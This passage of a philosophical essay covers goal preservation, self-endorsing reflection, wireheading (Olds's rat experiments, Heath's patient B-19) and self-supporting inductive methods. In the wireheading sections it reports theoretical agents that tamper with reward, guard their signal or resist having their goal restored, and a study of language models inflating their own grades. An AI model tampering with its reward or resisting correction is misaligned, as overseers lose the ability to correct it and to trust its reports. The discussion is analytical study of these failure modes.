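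In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue then, and she knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. The critic seems right about goals like Gandhi's, because Gandhi wants people to stay alive whether or not he will still care about them tomorrow. The paper's argument works better for desires that matter only while they last, such as a craving for cake. Someone who loses the craving has no reason to regret not eating the cake.

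Gandhi's reasoning protects whatever goal an agent already has. If someone slipped him the pill and then offered him the antidote, the murderous Gandhi would refuse it because he would expect it to lead to fewer murders. Yudkowsky (2016) calls a property a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom* if it can vary between self-modifying agents and each agent prefers to keep its own version. Goals are his main example, but he thinks some ways of making decisions and some starting assumptions about probability also qualify.

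Yudkowsky contrasts these properties with faults that an agent would fix as it improved itself. An agent that can't beat people at poker, or that misunderstands general relativity, has a reason to fix the problem, because better understanding helps with almost any goal. An agent that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing has no such reason to change what it wants.

Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment, agreed in a reply that such properties will not fix themselves. He said designers could try to find the right settings in advance, or build a system that defers to what people judge to be right, or would judge to be right after reflection. Such a system might drop its interim way of making decisions if people would reject it. Christiano thought the second approach much more promising, partly because a system must be able to defer to people anyway to learn their values.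 He was also not convinced that imperfect interim settings would lead to disaster, since he knew of no compelling examples that would affect the designs he had in mind.

Deference helps with the problem of self-approval because the agent no longer makes the final judgment of its own state. A person can do something similar by asking a trusted friend whether their new outlook is an improvement. But the agent must remain willing to defer as it changes, and the people it defers to have fixed points of their own.

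### Reflection that judges itself

A person who reflects on their morality may adjust principles and judgements until they no longer feel any urge to change them. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015), Stuart Armstrong pointed out a weakness in this stopping rule. It requires only that the final morality be consistent by its own standards. One hopes that the person's original intuitions shape the result, but the rule doesn't check whether they do. If the process goes badly wrong, the result can still pass, and the person will have no wish to reflect further. Some people who believe in objective moral truths might be glad that the test ignores the starting point. Armstrong replies that these processes have many possible end states, so passing the test does little to identify the right one.

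Armstrong also argued that errors tend to make reflection stop too early. Suppose someone is trying to reconcile the preservation of cultures with the freedom of individuals, and values both. This is hard, and it becomes much easier if they discard one of the values at any point. They then have no conflict left to think about, and the discarded value is unlikely to return because they no longer care about it. Someone might also become so enchanted by an imagined future that they overwrite their own objections to it.

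Small risks of this kind add up over many steps. Suppose that each step of reflection carries a 2 per cent chance of entering a state with no exit. The chance of entering one within 100 steps is then 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. If the risk per step is only 0.2 per cent, the chance is about 18 per cent over 100 steps and about 86 per cent over 1,000.

These figures assume that the risk never falls. If it halves with each step because the person learns from near misses, the total risk stays below 4 per cent, however long the reflection lasts. The figures depend just as much on the state having no exit. If the person had an 18 per cent chance of leaving at each step, they would spend only about a tenth of the time in the state in the long run. Friends, books and institutions often provide exits by preserving a value that one person has dropped, but they don't always succeed. One of Armstrong's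 readers gave the example of honouring one's ancestors, which most Westerners have largely stopped doing although it conflicts with few of their other values. The reader suggested that this is because it takes effort and ancestors don't complain.

A state with no exit can also be a good one. People who have understood a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational rarely go back to doubting it. The 87 per cent is therefore the chance of getting stuck, and how often that is bad depends on the states in question. Armstrong's examples suggest that many of them are simplifications, and one reader proposed that resolving an inconsistency should never make a morality less complex. Another reader replied that someone who drops a rule for treating people of different races differently ends up with a morality that is simpler and, on some views, more consistent. Most people would also call it better,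 so a ban on simplification would block some good moral changes as well as bad ones.

Other remedies Armstrong listed were reducing the errors, specifying the right values beforehand, staying close to the starting point, and learning what bad end states have in common in order to avoid them. Staying close to the starting point is the easiest, but it gives up most of the possible gains from reflection.

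### Lives without an endpoint

In a comment on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Kaj Sotala questioned whether there should be a final state at all. Values adapt to circumstances, circumstances keep changing, and no society has yet arrived at a set of values and kept it. Perhaps we should instead ask what we want the process of change to be like.

Nate Soares argues in *Rest in motion* that people wear themselves out by treating work as a finite list with rest at the end, when laundry, meals and repairs never stop coming. He recommends aiming for a state in which one does what needs doing at a pace one can keep up. Scripter's *Meaningful Rest* cites a similar idea from philosophy, Kieran Setiya's defence of "atelic" activities, such as spending time with friends, which do not aim at an end point. It also cites Antti Kauppinen's observation that many of these activities are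 still projects, whose purpose is to sustain something valuable over time.

All of this counts against thinking of the best life as motionless, but a life can stay fixed in one respect while everything else in it changes. Someone who cooks, works and sees friends every week for forty years may keep the same values and contentment throughout. Such a life can still fail to meet the person's own goals. Friendship has no point of completion, but a friendship can go badly for years while both people keep meeting every Thursday out of habit. We should judge goals like this over the whole course of a life rather than by its last state, and we can't tell how well a pattern meets them from the fact that it lasts.

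Judging the process is also difficult, because a series of acceptable steps can lead somewhere unacceptable. Suppose a person accepts any change that removes no more than 1 per cent of what they currently care about. After 100 such changes, as little as 37 per cent of the original may be left. Armstrong's *Integral versus differential ethics* illustrates this pattern with an argument about populations. It seems good to add happy people to the world, and not bad to share happiness more equally. Repeating these two steps often enough leads to the "repugnant conclusion", that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Someone who reasons "differentially" accepts this conclusion because each step seemed sound, while someone who reasons "integrally" rejects it and infers that one of the steps must have been wrong.

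In *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*, Armstrong proposed using both kinds of reasoning to guard against bad end states. Self-consistency could guide each step, but a check on the overall result could overrule it. He admitted that such checks look less elegant and are harder to justify, since the step they block may be no worse than the one before it. A reader objected that a clash between the steps and the result shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, and it could as easily be in one's view of the result. That is a good reason to re-examine both, but Armstrong replied, plausibly, that when the clash is between two sets of values, more careful calculation may not settle it, and one has to choose which values to give up.

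Another reader described a case where step-by-step improvement fails. Someone keeps improving their situation a little, through fame, company or drugs, and eventually finds that they prefer the situation they started from. If they prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, no goal score can represent their preferences, and following them means cycling through the three states forever. They would notice the problem only by comparing their present state directly with an old one. This comparison is harder when the steps have also changed their goals, because they now judge both states by the later goals. Checking the whole series of changes therefore requires a record of the earlier goals, or another person who still holds them.

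## Wireheading as a stable state that few would choose

When goals drift step by step, a person can forget what they used to want. In wireheading, the goal may stay the same, but the signal that normally indicates success no longer depends on it. In the 1950s psychologists ran wires into the brains of rats, and Larry Niven's science fiction later popularised the word "wirehead" for people addicted to an electric current in the brain.

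### Rats at the pedal

James Olds discovered the effect while at McGill University in Montreal. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he gave a rat quarter-second shocks to the brain as it wandered an open field, and noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner (1954) published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation*.

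Four years later, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) described the method and the follow-up studies. A rat could step on a pedal to send a weak current into its brain for at most half a second, and had to let go and press again to get more. With the current off, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. With the current on and the electrode in a rewarding place, they pressed 200 times or more in the first hour. Rates were about 200 an hour at the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus (a region at the base of the brain that helps to regulate hunger and sex), and up to 7,000 at the most effective site. In an early trial with 76 electrodes spread through the midbrain and forebrain, rats sought the current at 36 sites, avoided it at 11 and showed no clear response at the rest.

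Olds wondered whether the box itself was producing a kind of compulsion, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. By the end of the test, hungry rats ran as fast for the current as other hungry rats ran for food. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. They had not yet had any current that day when they made these runs, so they were evidently running for something they remembered.

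In another test, a rat could stimulate its brain three times at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to reach a second lever. The shock grew stronger until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats tolerated stronger shocks for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours tolerated for food.

Some rats had access to the pedal for two days without a break. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain behaved differently. One seems to have had enough after 1,000 presses, since it pressed that many times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or all 24.

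In another experiment, Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that delivered the same brief brain stimulation, but one also raised the strength of the current slightly and the other lowered it. Two rats, tested for four and six hours, switched between the levers and kept the current within fairly narrow bounds. This doesn't fit the usual picture of an animal that always turns the pleasure up as far as it will go. One possible reason is that a stronger current reaches more cells. Olds found places in the hypothalamus where raising the current made rats press less for a while, apparently because it had spread to neighbouring cells whose stimulation was unpleasant. A moderate current may therefore be best for the rat, even when a stronger one is available.

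### Wanting and liking

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, let human patients stimulate themselves in the same way. The best known is Patient B-19, whose case Heath published in 1972. He was an unhappy man with a drug problem whom the military had expelled for homosexual tendencies, and Heath hoped the electrodes would "cure" him of being gay. BBC's *The science of addiction*, which rightly calls the experiment shameful, reports over 1,000 presses a session. Gizmodo reports 850 in three hours, or about one every 13 seconds, and adds that he did not want Heath to unhook him.

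Most people took this as a sign of great pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge doubted this after reading the records in 2004, because B-19 did not seem to be enjoying himself as much as his pressing suggested. Berridge distinguishes wanting a reward from liking it. His review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* attributes liking to a few small "hedonic hotspots" that are easily disrupted, and wanting to a larger and more robust system that uses dopamine. If an electrode acts mainly on the wanting system, a person could keep pressing the button and get little pleasure from it.

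Other human cases suggest the same. Heath had concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a 1963 report on two patients, that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. José Delgado's book *Physical Control of the Mind* describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for seventeen weeks. It had several buttons and counted how often he pressed each one. His favourite button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached it and often felt impatient and anxious. He also had a medical reason to press it, since it greatly relieved his narcolepsy.

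The rate of pressing alone can't show whether the stimulation is enjoyable. Someone who takes another spoonful of ice cream every 13 seconds probably likes it. Olds's pedal also gave at most half a second of current per press, so a rat that wanted a steady supply had to keep pressing. Patients' reports of the experience are better evidence, but they are mixed.

Even liking a state is different from judging that one ought to stay in it. We can't tell from the number of presses whether B-19 was more like Frankfurt's willing addict or his unwilling one. B-19's wish to stay connected is closer to endorsement than anything a rat can express, but a craving would also explain it. The experiments show that stimulation can keep a subject pressing for as long as the body allows, but not whether anyone in that condition approves of it.

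### Why a mind would stop there

In theory, wireheading can be stable even without electrodes. Suppose a mind compares states only by an internal signal between 0 and 1, changes state only when it expects a higher signal from another state, and can set the signal itself. Once the signal is at 1, the mind can't expect a higher one elsewhere, so it stays where it is, whatever happens in the outside world. If the signal was meant to track whether a woman's brother is safe at sea, it will stay at 1 even after his ship sinks.

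A mind that looks ahead will compare totals over time, with much the same result. Africa and Ting (2025) prove a version of this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They assume that tampering is always available and always gives a signal of 1, while honest work gives at most r on average, where r is below 1. With the chess player's weighting of 0.9 per step, a mind that tampers forever gets a total of 10. If it does one step of honest work first and then tampers forever, it gets at most r + 9 on average. If r is 0.8, that is 9.8, so each honest step lowers the total from that point by at least 0.2, and the mind has no reason to take even one.

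In practice, somebody may cut the wire. If the chance of this is 5 per cent after each step, and the signal stays at 0 once the wire is cut, the expected total falls from 10 to about 6.9. A wirehead with foresight would therefore still have one task, because it could improve its prospects by guarding the signal even though the signal is already at its maximum.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau reached a similar conclusion in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave idealised agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses. A reward-seeking agent uses the box to show itself the maximum reward, a goal-seeking agent to show itself the goal, and a prediction-seeking agent to make its observations easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone, because made-up observations teach it nothing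 about the world. Ring and Orseau also conclude that if the environment can damage the agent's code, then under reasonable conditions the reward-seeking agent behaves just like an agent whose only task is to survive.

A mind that has rewritten its goal, by contrast, may have no reason to stay in its state. If the chess-playing agent now judges the future by its new goal, which scores every situation as 1, then winning, losing, being switched off and having the old goal restored all total 10. The agent is therefore indifferent between staying in its state and leaving it, and would not resist if its designers restored the old goal. In the earlier notation, A(m) contains every state, so the agent is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

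The agent would resist having its old goal restored if it judged each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment, because the change would lower its expected total from 10 to 6. Everitt and colleagues allow for both resistance and indifference. They think the worst case is an agent that cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards, and a milder one is an agent that doesn't mind being shut down, but they don't work out when each would occur. They use "wireheading" only for tampering with rewards or evidence that come from outside the agent, and treat rewriting one's goal as a separate problem.

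### Three ways to value a rewrite

Whether an agent would rewrite its goal depends on which goal it uses to evaluate future outcomes and whether it foresees that changing its goal will change its later choices. The hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents from the chess example therefore respond differently to the same choice.

Suppose the agent scores 6 by its present standards if it keeps its goal. If it rewrites the goal, it no longer cares how it plays and loses every game, which scores 0 by its present standards and 10 by the new ones.

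| Agent | Goal that scores the future | Expected total if it keeps its goal | Expected total if it rewrites | Choice | What it really gets, by its present goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later | 6 | 10 | Rewrites | 0 |
| Ignorant | Present | 6 | 6 | Either | 6 or 0 |
| Realistic | Present | 6 | 0 | Keeps | 6 |

The hedonistic agent can't do better than rewriting its goal, whatever the original goal was, because the rewrite gives it 1 at every step and no step can score more than 1. The ignorant agent gets its second 6 by mistake, because it assumes it will go on playing good chess after the rewrite.

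Everitt and colleagues prove that every successor the realistic agent chooses will act as well by the original goal as the original agent would have. If the agent now acts as well as possible by its original goal, appointing a successor that would act worse after some possible observation would lower the expected total, so the agent doesn't appoint it. The same argument then applies to the successor's own choice of successor, and so on. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as computing the same moves faster. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually gets into, so the agent might still be disposed to act badly in situations that its own choices rule out.

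This security has drawbacks, because the realistic agent may also change itself in two ways that would make it more stable and probably worse. If its designers meant its goal to change as it learned what people value, it will prefer to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning, because pursuing a later goal would serve its present one less well. It may also stop trying things out at random, since experiments usually lower its expected score.

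### Judging futures by present goals

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should score the futures it predicts by its current standards, instead of adding up the rewards it expects to receive. Abram Demski later developed the same idea as an answer to wireheading. The agent evaluates seizing its reward signal like any other plan, by predicting the resulting world, and finds that little would improve by its current standards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises later work by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, which uses causal diagrams to show when judging by the current reward removes an agent's incentive to tamper.

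Suppose someone offers the woman with a brother at sea a button that would make her certain he is safe. She should press it if she wants to feel certain, but if she wants him to be safe, pressing it wouldn't help. Most people have many goals that, like her brother's safety, concern more than their own feelings, which is why few would choose to be wireheads. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience one likes, draws on the same reluctance.

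How well the proposal works depends on what the goal is about. If the woman's goal is to receive letters saying that her brother is safe, forging them serves her present goal perfectly. The realistic chess player has the same weakness, since it could still tamper with the program that reports its wins. A goal that takes account of the agent's own actions helps, because it can exclude letters that the woman remembers forging. But she may find a trick that her goal doesn't cover. A goal about the brother himself would be safer, but this is difficult because everything she learns about him is evidence of some kind.

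### How a mind might come to want the signal

A mind may know about its reward signal without wanting to maximise it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies the brain, explains why in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He describes a mind that learns from rewards as an agent with desires plus a simple-minded "demon" that edits them. The demon acts only when a reward differs from what the agent expected. If the reward is higher than expected, the demon makes whatever the agent is thinking about at that moment more desirable.

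Suppose that eating a sweet gives a child a reward of 1, and that each sweet closes half the gap between that reward and what the child expected. The expected reward rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and reaches about 0.999 after ten sweets. Years later the child learns that sweets work by causing certain signals in the brain. The idea of these signals predicts the same reward, but the idea of sweets already predicts it almost perfectly, so there is almost no surprise left for the demon to act on. The child goes on wanting sweets and feels nothing in particular about the signals. Psychologists who study animal learning call a similar effect blocking.

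Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, wanting more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, wanting nothing else. He thinks almost all people have the weak drive and almost none have the strong one, because their brains also credit food, friends and many other things for rewards, so they want those things too. People also mind some changes to their preferences but not others. Byrnes would be happy to find himself preferring strawberry ice cream to chocolate one day, but he would care very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children.

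If this account is right, trying the electrode is far more dangerous than reading about it. The first press brings a large, unpredicted reward, and the demon attaches it to whatever is in mind, probably the button. Olds's rats fit this description. They first stepped on the pedal by chance, began to search eagerly after a single stimulation, and learned to press within a minute or two. People would then be unlikely to start wireheading, but anyone who did would find it hard to stop. The account is still a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes himself says it is a complicated question whether a robot would grab its own reward button.

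Africa and Ting tested whether language models come to inflate their own grades. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. The models graded their own answers in both of the conditions compared here, but the grade set the reward in only one. In the other, the reward came from an outside measure of quality. When Llama's grades set its reward on the summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 when the reward came from outside. Some of the inflation was overconfidence, since grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they didn't affect the reward, but the gap grew to about 0.92 when they did. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic and still got 75 per cent of the answers right, so a model can tamper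 without giving up the task. Tampering was about as easy as it could be, because the model only had to write down a high number. The experiment also can't show whether a model was pursuing reward or had picked up a habit of giving itself high marks.

### What could end it

A wirehead's state of mind stays fixed only if the signal keeps working, the body survives and nobody intervenes. Gómez-Emilsson (2016) of the Qualia Research Institute, a consciousness research group, favours wireheading in principle but argues in *Wireheading Done Right* that simple forms of it fail to meet several of these conditions.

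Drugs can't sustain constant bliss indefinitely, because each dose of a stimulant or an opioid tends to have less effect than the last, so the dose would have to keep growing. Stopping also brings on the opposite mood. Gómez-Emilsson thinks that electrodes avoid both problems. Olds's results support him for some sites, since rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing the pedal at the same rate for an hour a day over several months. But rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down when they had the pedal all day, which is evidence that he is wrong about other sites.

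The body interferes in other ways. The rat that slept after 26 hours and then resumed was strictly in a cycle, though one could call its preoccupation with the pedal fixed in the weaker sense. Animals that neglect food for the current will die unless someone feeds them. How rewarding the current is can also depend on the body's condition. Olds reports that hunger raised the rate of pressing at some sites and male hormones raised it at others. One castrated rat pressed for a current of 15 microamperes when its testosterone was high, but would not press even for 55 when its testosterone was low. The wire was the same throughout, so being able to turn on the current did not let the rat control how rewarding it was.

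Needs also limit how much reward an agent can collect, because relieving a hunger brings no more relief than there was hunger to begin with. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether this makes wireheading less tempting, using simulated agents that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three artificial needs that grew over time, and relieving them brought reward. An agent that never reached the goal could collect at most 0.75 per attempt, while every layout that Metoyer checked had a route to the goal that earned more. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without a button that reset their needs directly, but in only 2 of 80 with one.

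These agents did badly even by their own reward, so they don't fit the theoretical argument, which assumes that an agent finds the best state and settles there. Their choices stayed close to random, which looks more like a failure to learn than a craving. With a penalty of 0.1 for each button press, they learned the door task in every run, so their condition was also easy to end.

Outside interference ended the rats' pressing just as easily. In an early account that HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces, the experimenter switched off the current after half an hour, and the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A single shock from the experimenter started it pressing again. Pressing was thus stable only while the current was on, and the rat did nothing to protect its supply. Chlorpromazine, a tranquilliser, stopped the pressing completely in one rat but barely affected it in another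 whose electrode was further forward. A wirehead that guards its signal against all interference is so far only theoretical, and it would need much more foresight than a rat has.

Gómez-Emilsson adds two dangers that apply even if the bliss never fades. The first is that intense, energetic pleasure reinforces whatever a person is doing, and people on methamphetamine can repeat one activity for tens of hours. The second is competition from what he calls "pure replicators", minds that don't care how they or others feel and put all their effort into surviving and multiplying. If contented minds were less productive, pure replicators would gradually replace them, so a state that is stable for each individual could still disappear from the population.

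### A better design

To avoid these failures, Gómez-Emilsson proposes replacing the single blissful state with a cycle of three. He distinguishes fast euphoria, which is energetic and motivated, slow euphoria, which is relaxed, and spiritual euphoria, which concerns how one sees the big picture. Each kind becomes harder to feel the longer it lasts and makes the next one easier. His imaginary couple, Link and Leona, work energetically in the morning, are creative and contemplative in the afternoon and relax deeply at night. They always feel wonderful, but because the kind of euphoria changes and they never feel compelled to stay in one state, they can go on learning and earning a living.

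No one has built such a mind, and Gómez-Emilsson expects that it would take genetic engineering and billions of dollars of research. The cycle answers the objection about getting stuck, and it might help with tolerance if each kind of euphoria recovers while the others are active. His answer to the pure replicators is less convincing. He hopes that people who explore new states of consciousness could sell what they discover, but this depends on enough buyers caring how they feel.

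Gómez-Emilsson wants his wireheads to have an accurate picture of their surroundings and to feel good all the time. If Leona's brother drowned, she would know it and still feel wonderful, and many people would see that as a reason to refuse the treatment. She would learn nothing about her life from a mood fixed at 1, but her mood could instead range from 0.8 to 1 and fall when things went badly. As long as she could tell the levels apart, she would learn as much from it as from a mood that ranged from 0 to 1.

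## Beliefs and methods of reasoning that support themselves

People have to reason to find out how well they reason, so a way of reasoning can lead its users to approve of it without the device a wirehead needs to keep the signal high. David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), compared the problem to choosing among consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines along with other products. A buyer can't tell whose ranking to trust without already trusting one of the magazines.

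### Immodest methods

An inductive method is a rule for turning evidence into degrees of belief. People can also use it to estimate a quantity, such as the speed of a racehorse, by averaging the possible values and giving more weight to the more likely ones. A method's accuracy is also a quantity, so people can use a method to estimate its own accuracy and that of its rivals. Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate.

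Lewis argued that nobody can go on trusting a method that isn't immodest. Suppose a woman trusts method M, which isn't immodest because its own estimates rank method N as more accurate. If she really trusts M, she will believe those estimates and switch to N, so her trust in M is not a fixed point. The argument applies only to rivals that she could use on the evidence she has. A weather forecaster may believe that a colleague with satellite pictures is more accurate than she is, but she can't switch to the colleague's method without the pictures.

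But immodesty is not enough to make a method trustworthy. In an example Lewis took from the philosopher Stephen Barker, a fortune-teller looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and sees the answer "Yes". Lewis wrote that immodesty "is too easy to come by". We can reject a method for lacking it, but it helps us choose a method only if few of the otherwise acceptable ones have it.

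Lewis counted how many methods support themselves in a family that Rudolf Carnap had studied. Each method adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones, divided equally among the possible outcomes, and uses each outcome's share of the total as its probability. Suppose the sun has risen on all ten mornings that a person has observed. With λ = 2, which is Laplace's rule, they add one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary dark morning, and get a probability of 11/12 for the next sunrise. With λ = 0, they get 10/10 and are certain. If λ is very large, they stay at about 1/2 whatever they see.

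Lewis proved that exactly one method in this family is immodest on any given sample, if accuracy is measured by Carnap's average squared error. Requiring immodesty would therefore determine which method to use. When the sample is empty or everything in it is of one kind, that method is λ = 0, so someone who had seen a single sunrise would have to be certain of the next one. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable, but he kept immodesty as a requirement and preferred to reject Carnap's measure of accuracy.

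*Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (Lewis 1974) describes a different solution. Stephen Spielman proposed that an estimate of accuracy should ignore circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. Every one of Carnap's methods is then immodest on any evidence, so the requirement eliminates none of them and does not help anyone choose a value of λ.

The reason seems to be a general fact about squared error. If a person believes that an event has probability p, the squared error they expect from a forecast of x is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². This is smallest when x equals p, so they expect their own degree of belief to do better than any other number. If error is measured by plain distance instead, someone who gives the next sunrise a probability of 11/12 expects an average error of about 0.153 from their own forecast and only 0.083 from a forecast of 1, so they would recommend certainty.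 Whether a method is immodest therefore depends on the measure of accuracy as well as on the method.

### The rule that has never worked

Some methods that nobody should trust are also immodest. For example, a person who follows the reverse of Laplace's rule and has seen ten sunrises gives the next one a probability of 1/12. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning counter-induction. The table shows the squared error that a follower of each rule would expect from each of four forecasts for the eleventh morning.

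| Rule the person follows | Forecast of 1 | Forecast of 11/12 | Forecast of 1/2 | Forecast of 1/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (gives 1) | 0 | 0.007 | 0.250 | 0.840 |
| Laplace (gives 11/12) | 0.083 | 0.076 | 0.250 | 0.771 |
| Never learns (gives 1/2) | 0.500 | 0.424 | 0.250 | 0.424 |
| Reversed (gives 1/12) | 0.917 | 0.771 | 0.250 | 0.076 |

In every row, the smallest number is the one for the person's own forecast. The counter-inductor rates a forecast of 1/12 exactly as highly as Laplace's follower rates one of 11/12.

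In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky imagines asking counter-inductors why they keep using rules that never seem to work, and they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" By their own rule, a record of failure is evidence for the method. Suppose the counter-inductor expected darkness on all ten mornings and was wrong every time (on the first, the reversed rule gives 1/2, so they had to guess). By Laplace's rule, a method with that record has a 1/12 chance of being right next time. The counter-inductor judges records by the reversed rule too, and gets 11/12. After a thousand failures, they would be more confident still.

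People who reason by counter-induction would trust their rule less if it began to succeed. If the sun now failed to rise for ten mornings in a row, their forecasts would be right every time. Added to the ten earlier failures, these ten successes would lower their confidence in the rule from 11/12 to 1/2. Someone who reasons by induction would instead lose trust in their method if it kept failing. Either could in principle find that their method had failed its own test, so that possibility doesn't separate the good method from the bad one.

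The laws of probability don't distinguish between them either. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If they first thought every proportion of red was equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If they were sure the urn started with ten of each colour, seven red balls and four white ones are left, and the chance is 7/11. Both calculations are correct. Similarly, someone certain that each sunrise used up one of a limited stock of "yes" slips in a great barrel could properly become less confident of sunrise every day.

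Yudkowsky gives up on persuading the counter-inductor. He thinks no argument could convince a mind that had no way of reasoning yet, any more than it could convince a rock. He proposes treating "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question and investigating it with the best reasoning one has. He finds specific reasons for doubt, since human brains evolved for life on the savanna and not for mathematics. He also finds an explanation of why brains work at all, which is that natural selection would quickly have eliminated creatures that expected the opposite of whatever had happened before.

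This explanation relies on induction, as Yudkowsky admits. He distinguishes between refusing to question an assumption and continuing to examine it with a mind that depends on it. He also gives an example of useless circular reasoning, a sheet of paper with two sentences on it, one stating that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If people could learn an atom's mass by believing the sheet, they could learn about anything without observing it. Even someone who believed the sheet couldn't explain how it came to match the atom, whereas there is a plausible explanation of how creatures that learn from experience came to be roughly right about their surroundings.

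None of this would persuade a counter-inductor, who would take the extinction of everyone who reasoned that way as evidence that the method will work next time. Yudkowsky concedes that he can't stop a believer in the sheet of paper from calling it a legitimate loop either. But nobody is a counter-inductor about everything, since such a person would expect every fire that had burned them to be cool next time. Real cases are local, like the roulette player who has lost all evening and concludes that he is due a win. He reverses the rule at the table but uses ordinary induction to find his car afterwards, so he can discover his mistake by his own standards. Yudkowsky similarly describes people losing their religious faith by noticing, while they still believe, that prayers go unanswered and that parts of the story make no sense even on its own terms, rather than by assessing their religion from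 a neutral state of mind.

### Arguments that use the rule they defend

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether an argument of Yudkowsky's kind can justify anything. *NMA Reliabilism and a Methodological Version of the Generality Problem* distinguishes premise-circular arguments from rule-circular ones, and the defence depends on this distinction. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, as when somebody argues that a book is reliable because the book is reliable and states that it is. An argument is rule-circular if it uses a rule to conclude that the same rule is justified, but doesn't include that conclusion as a premise. "Induction has usually worked, so it will usually work" is rule-circular because its only premise is about the past, and the step to the future is itself an induction. Richard Braithwaite, Max Black, James Van Cleve, David Papineau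 and Stathis Psillos have defended arguments of this type.

As philosophers usually read it, David Hume's sceptical argument makes the inductive defence of induction worse than ordinary induction, because the defence is circular as well as unjustified. Lipton, in *Tracking Track Records*, finds it implausible that methods have a fundamentally different standing from claims about the world. If induction is a fair way to evaluate a theory of tides, it ought to be a fair way to evaluate a method too. That seems right for people who already accept induction, and they can use it to learn that some methods are better than others, but it gives people who doubt induction no reason to accept it.

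Logic has the same problem. Modus ponens is the rule that allows someone who accepts "if p then q" and p to conclude q. Boghossian's essay in *New Essays on the a Priori* (2001) points out that both inferential and non-inferential justifications for it look bad. An inferential justification will almost certainly use modus ponens, and a non-inferential one seems to need some faculty for simply seeing that the rule is valid. Boghossian later defended the circular route, as Michael Dummett had before him. *Knowledge of Validity* explains that advocates of this route claim only that people who already use modus ponens can come to be justified in believing it valid, and don't offer the argument to a sceptic who refuses to use the rule.

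Counter-induction is the hard case for rule-circular justification. The argument "Counter-induction has always failed, so it will work next time" also has a true premise and reaches its conclusion by the rule it defends. If rule-circular arguments could justify a rule by their form alone, this one would justify counter-induction. Armando Cíntora Gómez, in *¿Es legítima la justificación...*, concludes that Papineau's version is not a genuine justification. Defenders usually answer that a rule-circular argument can justify its conclusion only if the rule is in fact reliable, and that a person can benefit from this without first knowing that it is. On that view, the inductive argument succeeds and the counter-inductive one fails, though each looks equally good to the person who gives it. This answer is coherent, but it makes the difference between the two people depend entirely on whether their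 rules are reliable, which neither can check without using their own rule.

The Fixed Point Thesis, which Titelbaum defends in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, bears on this dispute. It holds that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality". Titelbaum means that truths about what is rational are fixed because no evidence could ever make it rational to believe the opposite. He is not referring to fixed points of a function or to states that thinking leaves unchanged. He restricts the thesis to truths that people can know without observation. If Frank writes a requirement of rationality on a napkin, for example, somebody can be misled about what is written on it without being irrational.

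Titelbaum argues from the premise that it is irrational to hold an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose a juror's evidence requires her to believe the defendant is guilty, but she thinks rationality forbids this belief. If she believes he is guilty anyway, she holds an attitude she considers irrational. If she doesn't, she lacks a belief her evidence requires. Either way she is irrational, so her mistake about rationality can't be part of a fully rational state of mind.

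If Titelbaum is right, and if people can know without observation that rationality requires induction, then the counter-inductor's approval of their own method is a further mistake of reasoning, not an excuse for the method. Titelbaum's thesis also has the surprising consequence that when two equally able people reach different conclusions from the same evidence, whoever assessed it correctly should hold firm. This is hard to act on, since both will think they are that person.

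### Beliefs about where one's beliefs came from

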